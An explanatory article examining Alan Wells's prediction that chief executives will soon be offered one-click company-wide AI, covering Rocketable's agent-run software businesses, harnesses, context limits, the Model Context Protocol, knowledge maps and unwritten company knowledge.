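# Alan Wells's prediction of company-wide AI within six months

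## What Alan Wells predicted

On 24 August 2026, Alan Wells predicted on the social network X that in less than six months chief executives would be offered a one-click way to install "superintelligence" across their businesses. Wells is the founder of Rocketable, a San Francisco company that buys software businesses and tries to run them with AI instead of staff.

The source for the post is Ryan Merket's August 2026 report in RuntimeWire. The offer, the single click, the word "superintelligence" and the span of less than six months are from Wells. Merket added the description of the product as a company AI harness, meaning a layer of software that gives all the AI agents in a business shared access to its knowledge, tools, permissions, goals and results. The date of 24 February 2027 is a calculation, six months from 24 August 2026, and not a quotation. By 6 December 2026, 104 of the 184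 days had passed.

Wells had set out the reasoning behind the prediction earlier, in a launch post on the *Rocketable* page of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed the company in its Winter 2025 batch. Wells argued there that existing AI models already had the raw intelligence for most jobs in a large software company, but that the tools to replace a whole organisation chart with AI did not yet exist. The August prediction amounts to a claim that those tools are about to arrive as a finished product that a chief executive can simply switch on.

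### Models, agents and harnesses

A model is a trained AI system that reads input and produces text, code or decisions. The models here are large language models, which work by continuing a piece of text. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", to which a model will almost certainly add "mat". A model writes an essay, a plan or a working program in the same way when the text so far calls for one. But it only produces text, so on its own it cannot open a customer's account or send an email.

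Suppose a customer complains to a software company that it charged them $49 twice in October. A model given only this message can write a courteous reply but can't check whether the complaint is true. Now suppose ordinary software surrounds the model and passes it the complaint along with a list of available tools: look up a customer, list the charges on an account, issue a refund, send a message. The model outputs a request to list the charges. The software runs the lookup and adds the result, two $49 charges on the same day, to the text the model reads next. The model then outputs a request for a refund. The software checks that request against a limit (say, no refund above $100 without a manager's consent), sends the money and reports back to the model. The model writes the reply to the customer, and the loop stops.

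The surrounding software is the harness, and the model running inside it is an agent. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison writes that "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Usage varies somewhat. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka distinguishes a coding harness, which helps a model write and edit programs, from an agent harness, a broader term not specific to programming. Raschka counts OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as coding harnesses. A company AI harness is broader still, since it has to serve people who handle invoices and contracts as well as those who write code.

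All of this vocabulary is recent. In *Fragments*, notes from a retreat on the future of software development, Fowler (2026) recalls that nobody at the first such retreat, early in 2026, had heard of "harness engineering". By July it had its own session. Much of the discussion there was about deciding what a model should see. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, has grown, but Fowler notes that models typically attend to only part of what is in it. One participant therefore kept the standing instructions for coding agents under 200 lines. This is a problem for a company-wide system, because putting every document a business owns into the window would not ensure that the agent notices the one that matters.

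Some evidence also supports Wells's expectation that progress will come from the harness. In October 2026 Google Research released Harness², an open-source system that rewrites the prompts, memory, tools and workflows around a model without changing the model itself. Smith (2026) reports early gains of up to 11.8 points in *Google Research Releases Harness² to Improve AI Agents Without Retraining Models*. Typical gains were smaller, and a higher test score does not mean that AI can run a finance department. Still, better surrounding software can apparently make the same model more useful, and vendors can ship software quickly.

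### What a company harness has to supply

The agent in the billing example has one job. A business has many, and they run into one another. The double charge might come from a fault in the checkout code, in which case an engineering agent should repair it, a finance agent should correct the October revenue, and the support agent should write to everyone else whom the fault affected. Merket's description names five things that a shared harness would have to provide for that to happen:

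- Knowledge, such as the refund policy, the customer's contract and the fact that engineers changed the checkout page on the day of the charges.
- Tools, which let agents read from and act in the company's other programs. A connector, the software that joins an agent to one such program, might link the support agent to the payment system.
- Permissions, which determine that the support agent may refund $49 but not $4,900, and that it may read billing records but not salaries.
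- Goals, so that an agent with the task of closing complaints quickly does not refund everybody, at the expense of an agent with the task of protecting revenue.
- Feedback on results: whether the customer stayed, whether the repair held, and whether the complaints stopped.

Wells's own list, in the Y Combinator post, names four things agents need to run a software company with no employees: common goals, integration across functions, feedback loops tied to product metrics, and training in how to allocate resources. Goals and feedback are on both lists, and integration across functions presupposes shared knowledge and tools, but Wells leaves out permissions. Wells's example of good practice is a support agent that has access to the source code and the production databases (the live records the product runs on) and can propose changes to the code. An owner who runs the business alone can accept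 the risk of such access personally, but the chief executive of a firm with 2,000 employees has to decide which people, and now which agents, may see the payroll.

### Where the prediction is ambiguous

A vendor offers a product by putting it on sale, whatever the product then does. The wording of the prediction therefore commits Wells only to the claim that chief executives will be able to buy the product, which is much weaker than the claim that it will run their companies. Offers also vary in degree. A vendor may announce a product, admit a few selected customers to a trial, or sell it to any business that pays. A demonstration with a waiting list is hardly an offer to chief executives in general, since most of them could not accept it.

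The single click raises a separate problem. One click can install an app on a phone because every phone of that type gives the app the same interfaces, but companies are not uniform in this way. The $100 limit on refunds may be written in a policy document, set in the payment system, or known only to a longtime support manager. A vendor could truthfully advertise one-click installation even if people then had to spend months connecting programs, correcting old records and settling who may approve what.

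Wells could reply that agents might do the setup themselves. They could read the company's systems, infer the rules from past decisions and ask staff about anything the records don't cover. That seems plausible for much of the work, since setup is largely reading documents and writing software. It is less plausible for the decisions. An agent can discover that two managers apply different refund limits, but someone with authority over both managers has to choose between the limits. How far a single step can go therefore depends on how much of a company's setup is finding facts and how much is making choices that nobody has made yet.

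Wells's experience comes from the easy end of that range. Wells reports in the Y Combinator post that the first business was small enough for its source code, documentation, recent support issues and customer surveys to all fit inside a model's context window. Wells also says that one reason to buy companies instead of selling tools to them is that an owner can ignore the data silos and corporate politics that keep most companies from getting full value out of AI. A one-click product would face those same obstacles at the companies run by the chief executives in the prediction.

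### The meanings of "superintelligence"

Superintelligence usually means an intellect better than the best humans at nearly everything. Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers differ over the details but that the word typically refers to something hypothetical. Guy Zidkia, the chief executive of mylo AI, told Giella that it means intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has used the word for systems a thousand times more capable than people in every field, and doubts that humanity could keep control of them. If Wells meant superintelligence in this sense, the prediction would be among the boldest anyone has made about AI.

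Wells's earlier writing suggests that he uses "superintelligent" more loosely. According to the Y Combinator page, "superintelligent agents within each function" will not be enough to run a company. That makes little sense under the usual definition, because an intellect that outdid the best humans at nearly everything would also outdo them at coordinating a business. Wells seems to mean an agent that beats people at one function, such as support or marketing, but still needs a harness to connect it with the others. Chess programs have had this kind of narrow superhuman skill since the 1990s.

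Five weeks after the prediction, the word acquired a third use. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A few days earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term with its own meaning. Giella reports that the order instead uses the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set, which includes an email spam filter.

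A more substantive legal definition may follow. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), and *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) gives the due date as 28 November. Only Congress could write the draft into law. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey observes in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definitions have so far stayed the same despite the change of name.

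Not everyone has accepted the name "super intelligence" either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, wrote in a post on X reported by Giella that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier model at or near the high bar the word implies. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate for present systems.

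Wells wrote before the order and cannot have been relying on it, but it matters for judging whether the prediction came true. A vendor that launches an ordinary set of office agents in January 2027 can call it superintelligence under the federal government's usage. A product page that uses the word is therefore no evidence that the product is superintelligent in the older sense.

### A weak and a strong reading

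On the weak reading, Wells predicted that a vendor would offer a company-wide agent system and present it as a one-step installation. Public evidence would make this easy to check. To count, a product would have to be on sale to businesses in general by 24 February 2027, cover several departments through one shared harness, and be described by its vendor as needing a single step. An agent for customer support alone would not count, and neither would a kit of parts from which a company's engineers build their own system. The product would not have to perform well.

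On the strong reading, one step will be enough for agents to do dependable work across a whole business. A launch cannot establish that. Customers would have to report how long it took to get from the click to the first useful work, how many people had to help, which departments the agents served, and how often staff had to correct them. Reports from companies with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence than the vendor's case studies, and results from established firms with old software and untidy records would be stronger evidence than results from a two-person start-up. If installations usually took months and a team of consultants, that would count against the prediction.

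Neither reading requires superintelligence in the usual sense. This is a charitable choice, but Wells's own argument supports it, because he argued that the models were already capable enough and only the software around them was missing. Agents no smarter than competent employees could meet the strong reading, provided that they were reliable and that a single step set them to work.

The two readings also differ in how long they take to confirm. A vendor could satisfy the weak one on the last afternoon before the deadline. Dependability takes longer to show, because a business has to go through at least a few billing cycles, staff changes and unexpected failures before anyone can say that its agents cope with them. A product that went on sale in late February 2027 might turn out to satisfy the strong reading, but nobody could know that by the 24th.

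## How Rocketable tries to run software companies with agents

Wells's prediction grew out of his experience running a small business. In 2023 he bought a profitable consumer software product through the marketplace Acquire.com, and he ran it alone for a year because he could not afford employees. He recalls on the Y Combinator page that he spent more time that year with language models than with other people. Most of the AI products he tried disappointed him because they helped a person do a job but never took it over. He wrote his own tools, found that they worked better with less effort, and decided to start Rocketable.

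Before that, he spent a decade automating physical work, on self-driving cars at Cruise, self-driving trucks at Uber and an irrigation assistant for farmers at Tule. Those years strongly influenced both his method and his confidence in it.

### From one product to a portfolio

Rocketable buys products that already have customers and revenue so that Wells can work on replacing the people who run them. It first targeted products with annual profits of $250,000 to $600,000. Wells planned to move on to larger businesses, partly to force himself to solve harder automation problems.

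On 12 March 2025, the day Wells presented Rocketable at Y Combinator, the investment firm Indie.vc introduced it on X as a plan for a one-person, billion-dollar software holding company (indievc, 2025). Indie.vc had been looking for a business that could reach $100 million in revenue with fewer than ten employees, and it agreed to invest by the end of its first meeting with Wells. The investment data provider Preqin dates a $6.5 million seed round to May 2025 and lists Indie Enterprises, True Ventures and Y Combinator as current investors. Rocketable raised the money to buy more products and build the AI systems to run them.

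Rocketable still needed people for the second of these jobs. Y Combinator lists Rocketable's team size as two, and the company's job advertisement *Founding Engineer* offered base pay of $200,000 to $250,000 to someone who would design a platform for running a whole portfolio of businesses "without human intervention". That salary would take between a third and all of the annual profit of a product in Wells's target range. The engineering therefore pays for itself only if Rocketable can reuse it across many products, which is a large part of the case for a holding company.

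### The full-context method

Wells thinks a model can answer customers' questions about a product better without the help articles that support employees usually consult. In Rocketable's *Ideas Every LLM Product Builder Should Steal from Self-Driving Cars [Part 1]*, a newsletter post from early 2025, he describes evaluating six AI support tools. They relied on help articles or similar documents, and none could connect directly to his source code and user database. He built a workflow that connects to both. It gives the model the product's entire source code. When an account holder writes in, the workflow adds a snapshot of that person's data, standing instructions and the question, and the model writes a reply.

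Suppose a golf app customer asks why Saturday's round is missing from her statistics. The only explanation in the help article is that rounds appear once the player saves them, and she has saved hers. But the code leaves out rounds shorter than nine holes, and her data show that she recorded eight. A model with access to the code and her data can work out the answer, while one with only the article would probably tell her to save the round again.

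Wells extends the same idea to the whole business. His full-context method puts all its records, from source code to customer surveys, into the model's context window together, instead of having software search for excerpts that look relevant. The reasoning comes from self-driving cars. Engineers at Cruise and Waymo began with hand-written rules, which produced impressive demonstrations but could not handle unusual situations on real roads. Over time, they replaced many of the rules with models that learned from raw data. Wells regards help articles as hand-written rules too, because a person has already decided what to leave out.

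The analogy is only partly sound. Engineers improved self-driving systems by training them on the data, whereas Wells's workflow gives an existing model more to read without training it. Source code also shows what a program does, but it is not a reliable guide to what the program should do. If the nine-hole rule were a programmer's mistake, the model might explain it to the customer as a feature, and the only sign of the error would be a help article that promised statistics for every round. The method gives the model less information outside the software industry, because a construction firm has no source code that determines what happens on its sites.

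### How much fits in a context window

The amount of text a model can accept at once is a further limit. An imaginary software firm might have 100,000 lines of code, 200 help articles and 1,000 recent support tickets. At 10 tokens per line, 1,000 per article and 300 per ticket, that comes to 1 million tokens of code, 200,000 of articles and 300,000 of tickets, or 1.5 million in total. The flagship Gemini models that Wells used in early 2025 accepted 2 million tokens, so they could take all of this and a long question, while a model with a 1-million-token limit would have room only for the code.

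Wells's real product was about this size, with roughly 1.3 million tokens of source code alone. When he switched to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, the limit fell to 1 million tokens and he had to cut the code to fit. He still found the answers better. But someone or something then had to choose which code the model would see, and the method was meant to avoid that choice.

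A firm of 5,000 people who each write 2,000 words a day in emails, documents and chat messages would produce 10 million words, or about 13 million tokens, every working day. At that rate, they would fill a 2-million-token window in about 75 minutes. Window sizes vary among current models and keep changing, so a newer model may well hold everything from the small firm. But even a window of 200 million tokens, a hundred times the largest that Wells had, would hold only three weeks of what the large firm's staff write, without any of its code or old contracts. An agent there has to search the company's records and work from the selected excerpts that Wells was glad to do without.

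As Fowler noted, a model may overlook part of the material even when all of it fits. Wells's evidence that the method works is his own experience with one product.

### What a company without employees still needs

Wells's four requirements for a software company with no employees concern how functions such as customer support work with each other. The golf app can illustrate them. Suppose dozens of players complain about missing rounds. A support agent could keep politely explaining the nine-hole rule to each of them while they cancel their subscriptions.

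To do better, the support agent would need to share a goal with the other agents, such as keeping subscribers, so that a closed ticket did not count as success when the customer left. It would also need to coordinate with them. The engineering agent has to learn that the rule is driving people away, and the marketing agent should stop advertising the statistics page until somebody has changed it. After the change, all three agents need renewal figures so they can tell whether it helped. Wells hopes eventually to make running a software business something AI can learn by trial and error, with profit as the score.

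The fourth requirement, allocation of resources, means choosing between competing uses of them. If the business has $3,000 to spare this month, it can spend the money on the repair, spend it on advertising or keep it as profit. Each agent can make a reasonable case for its own function, so something has to weigh those cases against one another. In most companies, managers do this.

During his year alone, Wells was that manager. He set the goals, carried information between functions, and decided what to pay for. The year is therefore decent evidence that one capable person with good models can do the work of several people, but much weaker evidence that the agents could have managed without him. Wells claims only "a clear line of sight" to full automation, and when Rocketable advertised for its founding engineer, it had not yet built the platform that would run whole companies.

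### The argument from ownership

The support workflow shows one reason Wells bought companies instead of selling his tools to them. He suggests that vendors of support tools don't give their models access to source code and user databases mostly because they fear a model that can read both might leak the code or private data. As the owner, Wells could accept that risk himself, whereas a vendor has to persuade its customers to accept it. In a company with departments, that can mean persuading the engineers who look after the code, the security team that looks after the database and the head of support who chose the current tool.

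An owner can also try a change in the morning and withdraw it in the afternoon, and bears the loss if it goes wrong. The owner can judge the result by profit, growth or customer retention, while an outside vendor may never see those figures and have to rely on intermediate measures such as tickets closed.

Buying a software company does not by itself remove its staff. saas.group, another buyer of software businesses, owns 27 of them and has more than 400 people, about 15 for each business. The comparison is loose because saas.group uses AI throughout its work but does not share Rocketable's aim of running companies without staff.

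This argument supports Rocketable's strategy, but it also gives a reason to doubt the prediction. If ownership makes automation feasible, the ordinary companies Wells has in mind should find it harder. A chief executive can order every department to open its databases, but automating the work still depends on employees who know things the databases don't contain. Some of them will suspect, perhaps correctly, that they are helping to install their replacements. Wells met no such resistance with his first product because it had no staff.

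An ordinary company's size is also a disadvantage. Wells concluded from his first product that "smaller is actually better" for highly automated businesses. Rocketable can also choose simpler businesses to buy, whereas the head of an insurance company has to work with the one they have. According to Wordspike's *Building a One Person, Billion Dollar Software Company* (2025), an automated summary of Wells's filmed pitch to Indie.vc, he looks for products with many customers who each pay little, because they generate plenty of data, and advises against businesses that depend on specialist knowledge, such as actuarial services.

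The best reply on Wells's behalf is that somebody needs to work out how to automate a business only once, and then a vendor can package the lessons. The support workflow has three steps, and Wells said in 2025 that building a product around it was an obvious opportunity and that he would love to try one. Rocketable itself plans something close to a one-click installation, in which a single software change delivers a workflow that succeeds at one of its businesses to all the others. A vendor could send improvements to its customers in the same way, with safeguards against leaks already in place. A chief executive who saw competitors cutting their costs might also lose patience with departments that objected.

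This reply is convincing for companies like Rocketable's, meaning small subscription businesses that keep their code in one place and use common payment services. It becomes less convincing as companies get larger and more varied and have more conflicting rules, such as the two managers' refund limits, that no vendor can settle for them.

Wells also doesn't seem to have expected his own agents to work unsupervised from the start. If Wordspike's summary is accurate, he told Indie.vc that automation lowers productivity at first, while people check the agents' output and record the failures, and raises it only later. The newsletter post on self-driving cars likewise says that AI products still lacked a "supervised mode". On this account, a chief executive who clicked once would get a system that people had to watch closely for a while before it saved any work. That fits the weak reading of the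 prediction but is hard to reconcile with the strong one.

### Results, and Wells's interest in the forecast

A Rocketable business that had run for a year without people would be stronger evidence than any of these arguments. Alan Wells promises updates in his newsletter on what is working and what isn't. In December 2025, the newsletter index Reletter listed seven issues, the latest about five months old. Rocketable does not appear to have published results from its products. There is no public count of its businesses that operate without staff, and no public figures for profit before and after automation or for how often its agents make mistakes.

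The remaining evidence is Wells's testimony. He writes that the quality of his workflow's answers "astounded" him, and that his tools outperformed enterprise products whose makers had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. He knew the product well enough to recognise a good answer, but he was grading his own system, and he does not report how many questions he tried or how many answers he had to correct. A tiny private company has little reason to publish its accounts, so Rocketable's silence since then is not a sign of failure. But it does mean that the company's record supports the prediction only as far as one trusts Wells's judgement.

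Wells also has a commercial interest in the forecast. Rocketable has to attract investors and engineers, who are easier to win over if they believe company-wide automation is months away. But unlike a vendor, Rocketable planned to keep its tools to itself and profit from the businesses they run. If any chief executive could buy equivalent tools, rival acquirers could automate the same kinds of products, and the products' owners might prefer to automate them and keep the profits rather than sell. Wells has in effect predicted a product that would erode Rocketable's advantage, unless Rocketable sells it.

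## Giving agents a company's knowledge and tools

The kind of product Wells predicts would have to give agents at an ordinary company the records that explain what has happened and the means to act on them. Wells gave both to his own support workflow as its owner, and he could fit most of his records into one context window. In a larger company, the agent first has to find the records in programs that different departments bought at different times.

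### One request, step by step

Suppose an account manager at a software company asks an agent, "Why did this customer's invoice double?" The customer, an architecture firm, paid $600 for September and was billed $1,200 for October. The explanation is in the firm's contract, which halved the price for the first twelve months, ending on 30 September.

The agent first has to find the contract. It searches the billing system, the contract archive and the sales database, and some of the results may be out of date. If it uses a draft of the contract from before the two sides agreed on the discount, it may tell the account manager that the September bill was the mistake. Outdated information causes trouble in real companies too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use the firm's models. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account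 of the study, reports that one company's chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions.

Before the model reads anything, the harness has to check what the account manager is allowed to see. If only the legal department may open contracts, the agent receives the two invoices without the clause that explains them. Unless the harness indicates that something is missing, the agent can't tell whether the contract is restricted or doesn't exist, and it may guess at the missing information.

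Even with the right records, the agent can misread them, because departments use the same word for different things. The sales database might list the customer's September price as $1,200 and the billing system might list it as $600. Both would be correct if the sales database shows prices before discounts and the billing system shows them after. Nopanen (2026), in *Models Are Everywhere. Your Context Isn't*, imagines a management meeting at which the sales director puts quarterly revenue at 14.2 million, finance puts it at 13.6 million and a regional manager has a third figure. When someone asks the company's new agent, it confidently gives a fourth figure.

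Suppose the account manager decides to allow one more month at the old price, so the agent has to call a tool that credits $600 to the October invoice. It could credit a similarly named firm by mistake, or restart the discount for a whole year. It could also issue the credit twice, because if the billing system makes the credit but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may assume the request failed and send it again. The usual protection is a unique reference number on each request, which lets the billing system recognise a repeat and ignore it.

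An error an agent writes into a company's records does more lasting damage than a wrong answer, because the next agent to look at the account will take it as fact. It can also be hard to trace. At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft showed its Copilot assistant changing a customer record in Salesforce, another company's sales software. Hinchcliffe (2026) points out in *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* that if such a change is wrong, the company using the software will need evidence from both vendors.

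Small failure rates also compound. If each of the five steps (finding, checking, reading, calling and writing) succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole request succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For the whole request to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

An agent reaches the billing system and the contract archive through connectors. Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives connectors a common form. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest*, recalls that enthusiasm for MCP was huge through much of 2025 but faded once it became clear that an agent with a command line could do most of the same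 things more flexibly. A major revision of MCP on 28 July 2026 revived his interest. He considers a command line with internet access risky and finds MCP tools easier to audit and control.

Under the standard, each program has a server, which is software that offers tools, and the harness has a client that uses them. The client first requests a list of the server's tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a unique name, a description in ordinary language and a schema specifying the inputs the tool accepts. For example, a billing system might offer a tool named `list_invoices`, described as "List a customer's invoices for one month", that requires a customer number and a month. An entry may also specify the form of the output and include notes on how the tool behaves. The harness must treat those notes as untrusted unless it trusts the server, because a dishonest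 developer could label a tool that deletes records as harmless.

The model reads the descriptions and decides which tool fits the task. To look up the October invoice, it names the tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends a message like this one, which omits some housekeeping fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_invoices",
    "arguments": { "customer_id": "C-2041", "month": "2026-10" }
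  }
}
```

The server looks up the invoice and returns the result:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "1 invoice: $1,200, discount: none" }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

If the model had entered 13 as the month, the server would have marked the result as an error and included a description of the problem, so that the model could correct the month and try again. The standard classifies a call to a tool that doesn't exist as a different kind of error, which models are less likely to be able to fix.

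Willison's own server shows how much an agent can do with three simple tools, which list the databases, describe how one is organised and run read-only queries. When he connected it to Claude and asked what he had said recently about MCP, Claude ran seven queries to find out. In another test, he asked a model to count the notes on his blog. The model first considered whether to include drafts, which is a smaller version of the problem with the two September prices.

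The main argument for a common standard is that it reduces the number of connectors to build and maintain. A company with 5 models and 40 programs would need 5 × 40 = 200 connectors if every model needed its own connector to every program. With a standard, each model needs one client and each program needs one server, for a total of 5 + 40 = 45. Adding a sixth model would require 40 more connectors without the standard, but only one more client with it. The company may not have to write most of the 45 itself, since the maker of a popular accounting program can write one server for all its customers. This supports Wells's prediction, because a vendor could ship a harness that already connects to the programs most businesses use. Software that a company wrote for itself would still need its own server.

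But the standard covers the format of the messages, not their meaning. Two working connectors will deliver the $600 and the $1,200 without indicating which price the account manager wants.

It also leaves work to the companies that use it. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the protocol's designers originally planned for a single AI application connecting to a program on the same computer. The July revision suits large companies better, because a server no longer has to keep track of earlier messages and any of a company's machines can answer the next one. The model has to keep track of unfinished work instead. When a server opens a shopping basket, for instance, it returns a basket number that the model must include each time it adds an item. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) notes that the revision leaves retries,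 and protection against repeated actions, to other layers of software. Whoever sets up the billing connector therefore has to make sure that a second request for the same credit doesn't pay out again.

Two days before Wells made his prediction, the standard's lead maintainers published *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), which lists agent identity and security for large organisations among the priorities for future releases. Both matter a great deal once agents can issue credits as well as look up invoices.

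### Searching documents or maintaining a map

A connector gives the agent access to the contract archive, but the agent still has to find the right document among perhaps 30,000. The simplest solution is search. Software divides the documents into passages, indexes them by their words or approximate meaning, and returns the passages that best match the request. A company can set this up quickly, and it covers anything written down. But search can miss a relevant passage that doesn't resemble the question. The clause that explains the doubled invoice might be headed "introductory pricing" and never mention invoices. A passage also may not show that a later amendment replaced it.

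The alternative is to maintain a map of the company's data and work that records its customers, contracts, invoices and staff, and the links between them. The agent would start from the architecture firm, follow a link to its current contract, find the date the discount ended and compare it with the date of the October invoice. The map can also hold agreed definitions, so that "price before discount" and "price after discount" are separate entries.

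Microsoft IQ, which Microsoft relaunched at Ignite on 17 November 2026, combines search with a map of this kind. *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ* (Kesselman, 2026) presents it as a platform for managing the context that a company's agents share. One part, Work IQ, draws on the emails, meetings, chats and documents in Microsoft 365. Fabric IQ supplies business data and measures such as revenue, Foundry IQ covers documents and other unstructured material, and Web IQ adds web information. *Microsoft IQ* (Spcnet.it, 2026) reports that the platform shows users only the results they have permission to see, as the invoice example requires. According to Hinchcliffe, the core platform is already on general sale and needs no new subscription.

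In *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) bases the case for Work IQ on the volume of data in Microsoft 365, which he says takes in 90 billion emails, 15 billion chat messages and 10 billion new files every week. He argues that giving a model access to all this isn't enough, because the hard part is identifying what matters for the task. He says Work IQ solves this problem, but that is a vendor's claim about its own product.

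Foundry IQ is closer to a literal map. On the same day, Microsoft released a preview of knowledge graphs, which store information and the links between pieces of it. Microsoft's *Foundry IQ* (2026) gives the example of working out which products a new regulation affects. A search can find the regulation and the product sheets, but the agent still has to match them. A graph that already links products to their ingredients and the countries where they are sold would shorten that work considerably.

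However, a map needs upkeep, and an error in it can reach every agent that relies on it. On 12 August 2026, the panel of facts above Google's search results falsely showed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had died that day, while still listing him as the company's current head. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, reports that someone had apparently vandalised Altman's Wikipedia page, which an editor repaired after 41 minutes. A company's map could copy a mistake from a sales database just as easily, and fewer people would see it.

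A map also can't settle a disagreement by itself. In Nopanen's story, the meeting goes well the second time because everyone, including the agent, uses the same definition of revenue. Somebody with authority had to choose that definition, as with the two managers' refund limits. The sales director may have preferred the definition that gave 14.2 million.

Maps can also tie a company to one vendor. MCP makes it easier to connect a different model to the same programs, but Hinchcliffe argues that for a system to be portable, the company must also be able to take its links, instructions, policy decisions and records of past actions. A company that has spent a year correcting its map has a strong reason to stay with the vendor that hosts it.

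### How OpenAI's customers use context and tools

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, released on 12 August 2026, contains some data on how far businesses have got with this. It lists three things that agents need for meaningful work: context, tools and persistence. In the invoice example, the records are the context and the connectors are the tools. Persistence means that the agent keeps going until the task is finished, for instance by checking that the credit appeared on the customer's account.

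OpenAI ranked its business customers each month by how much text its models produced per active user. It compared the top 10%, which it calls frontier firms, with typical firms in the middle 10%. In January 2026, frontier firms generated 2.6 times as much text per user as typical firms, and by June they generated 8.3 times as much. They also used plugins more, which bundle reusable instructions with connections to a company's data and programs. A sales plugin, for example, can combine a team's playbook with its customer database. In a given week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used a plugin, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI itself.

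These figures fit the view that context and tools make agents more useful, but they don't prove it. Firms keen on AI may simply use more of everything. OpenAI also acknowledges that volume of text is an imperfect measure of value. Forlini points out that a companion paper finds no significant relationship between AI use and revenue per employee. Its revenue figures predate the employees' use of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether AI helped. Two of the paper's five authors were academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors.

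The 21% figure counts against Wells's prediction. Even at the firms that use OpenAI's products most intensively, about four in five active users didn't use a plugin in a given week. Some of them may have connected agents to company data in other ways, but this is still far from one harness that serves a whole business. Companies have also been cautious about granting access. LeadDev reports that, in an earlier OpenAI study, only one in four enterprises had given OpenAI secure access to company data inside their core tools. OpenAI concedes in its covering post, *From assistance to execution* (2026), that access alone may not be enough, and that staff training, shared ways of working, data infrastructure and governance can support wider use.

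Use is nevertheless spreading quickly. Between February and June, the number of people using OpenAI's Codex agent each week grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering, though the legal and sales teams probably started from low numbers. OpenAI says engineers adopted agents first because a codebase supplies clear context and tests show whether a change works, whereas much other office work comes with little context and no clear way to check the result. The invoice example fits this explanation well.

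### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Suppose the sales director had phoned the architecture firm in August and promised to extend its discount until the end of the year. The agent could then find the right contract, read it correctly and still give the wrong answer. Better search wouldn't help, because there would be no record of the promise.

Ioannis Antonoglou thinks that much of the important knowledge in companies is like this. Much of the context, he said, is that "we jump on a call, or someone shared something or said something". Antonoglou is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Reflection AI, which develops AI models, and previously worked on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He made the argument in October 2026 on Semafor's programme *Future Proof*. *The AI era will redefine business* (Albergotti, 2026) summarises his view: companies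 must discard what they have done for decades and find new ways to measure and carry out their work. *Data captures the output, not the work (Semafor)* (Neely, 2026) quotes his estimate that this will take "maybe a decade or two decades".

Neely, who advises companies on technology, agrees that companies keep transactions, documents and finished work, but almost never the reason a senior person called one client before another. Hinchcliffe gives a similar example from law. A company may have a written policy for approving contracts, but its legal team also knows which clause causes trouble in practice and which exceptions need a conversation with the general counsel.

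Antonoglou's estimate is compatible with the weak reading of Wells's prediction, because a vendor can sell a harness long before its customers have rethought their work. It is much harder to reconcile with the strong reading. Neely warns that Antonoglou sells the models he hopes will do the rebuilding, although that interest would seem to favour a shorter estimate. Anthropic's interviews lend some support to the idea behind the estimate, since people said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. They also suggest that some companies have already begun reorganising, so the first useful results need not take ten years.

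One reply to the objection is that companies can record more. Microsoft's *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (2026) acknowledges that every team has someone who remembers why it made a decision, and that agents lack this backstory. Work IQ is meant to supply some of it from meetings and chats. Antonoglou's own company, Reflection, has tried something similar for software teams. Its agent Asimov takes in team conversations as well as code and documents, according to Endeavor's *Ioannis Antonoglou*. AI Engineer's *RL for Autonomous Coding* describes the original design, in which several agents search large amounts of material and another combines their findings.

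Recordings would capture many decisions, but the sales director's call would have to be recorded too. Transcripts also include proposals that everyone later dropped, and people may say less when they know an agent is listening. Employees may also have personal reasons to withhold information. Huxiu reports that employees at one company would not tell an executive that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

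The more ambitious reply is that agents may not need the missing explanations because they could learn a job from its outcomes alone. Neely presents this as the strongest counter-argument. An agent might never hear about the sales director's promise, but still learn that customers who complain when a discount ends tend to leave unless it is extended. Antonoglou's career offers some encouragement. Sequoia Capital notes that after AlphaGo he co-led work on MuZero, which mastered several games autonomously. But a game has a clear score, and a program can play it millions of times. If 80% of customers renew without an extension and 85% renew with one, a standard statistical test would need about 900 customers in each group to detect the difference reliably. A firm with 300 customers cannot run that experiment, though a vendor that pooled results from many firms could.

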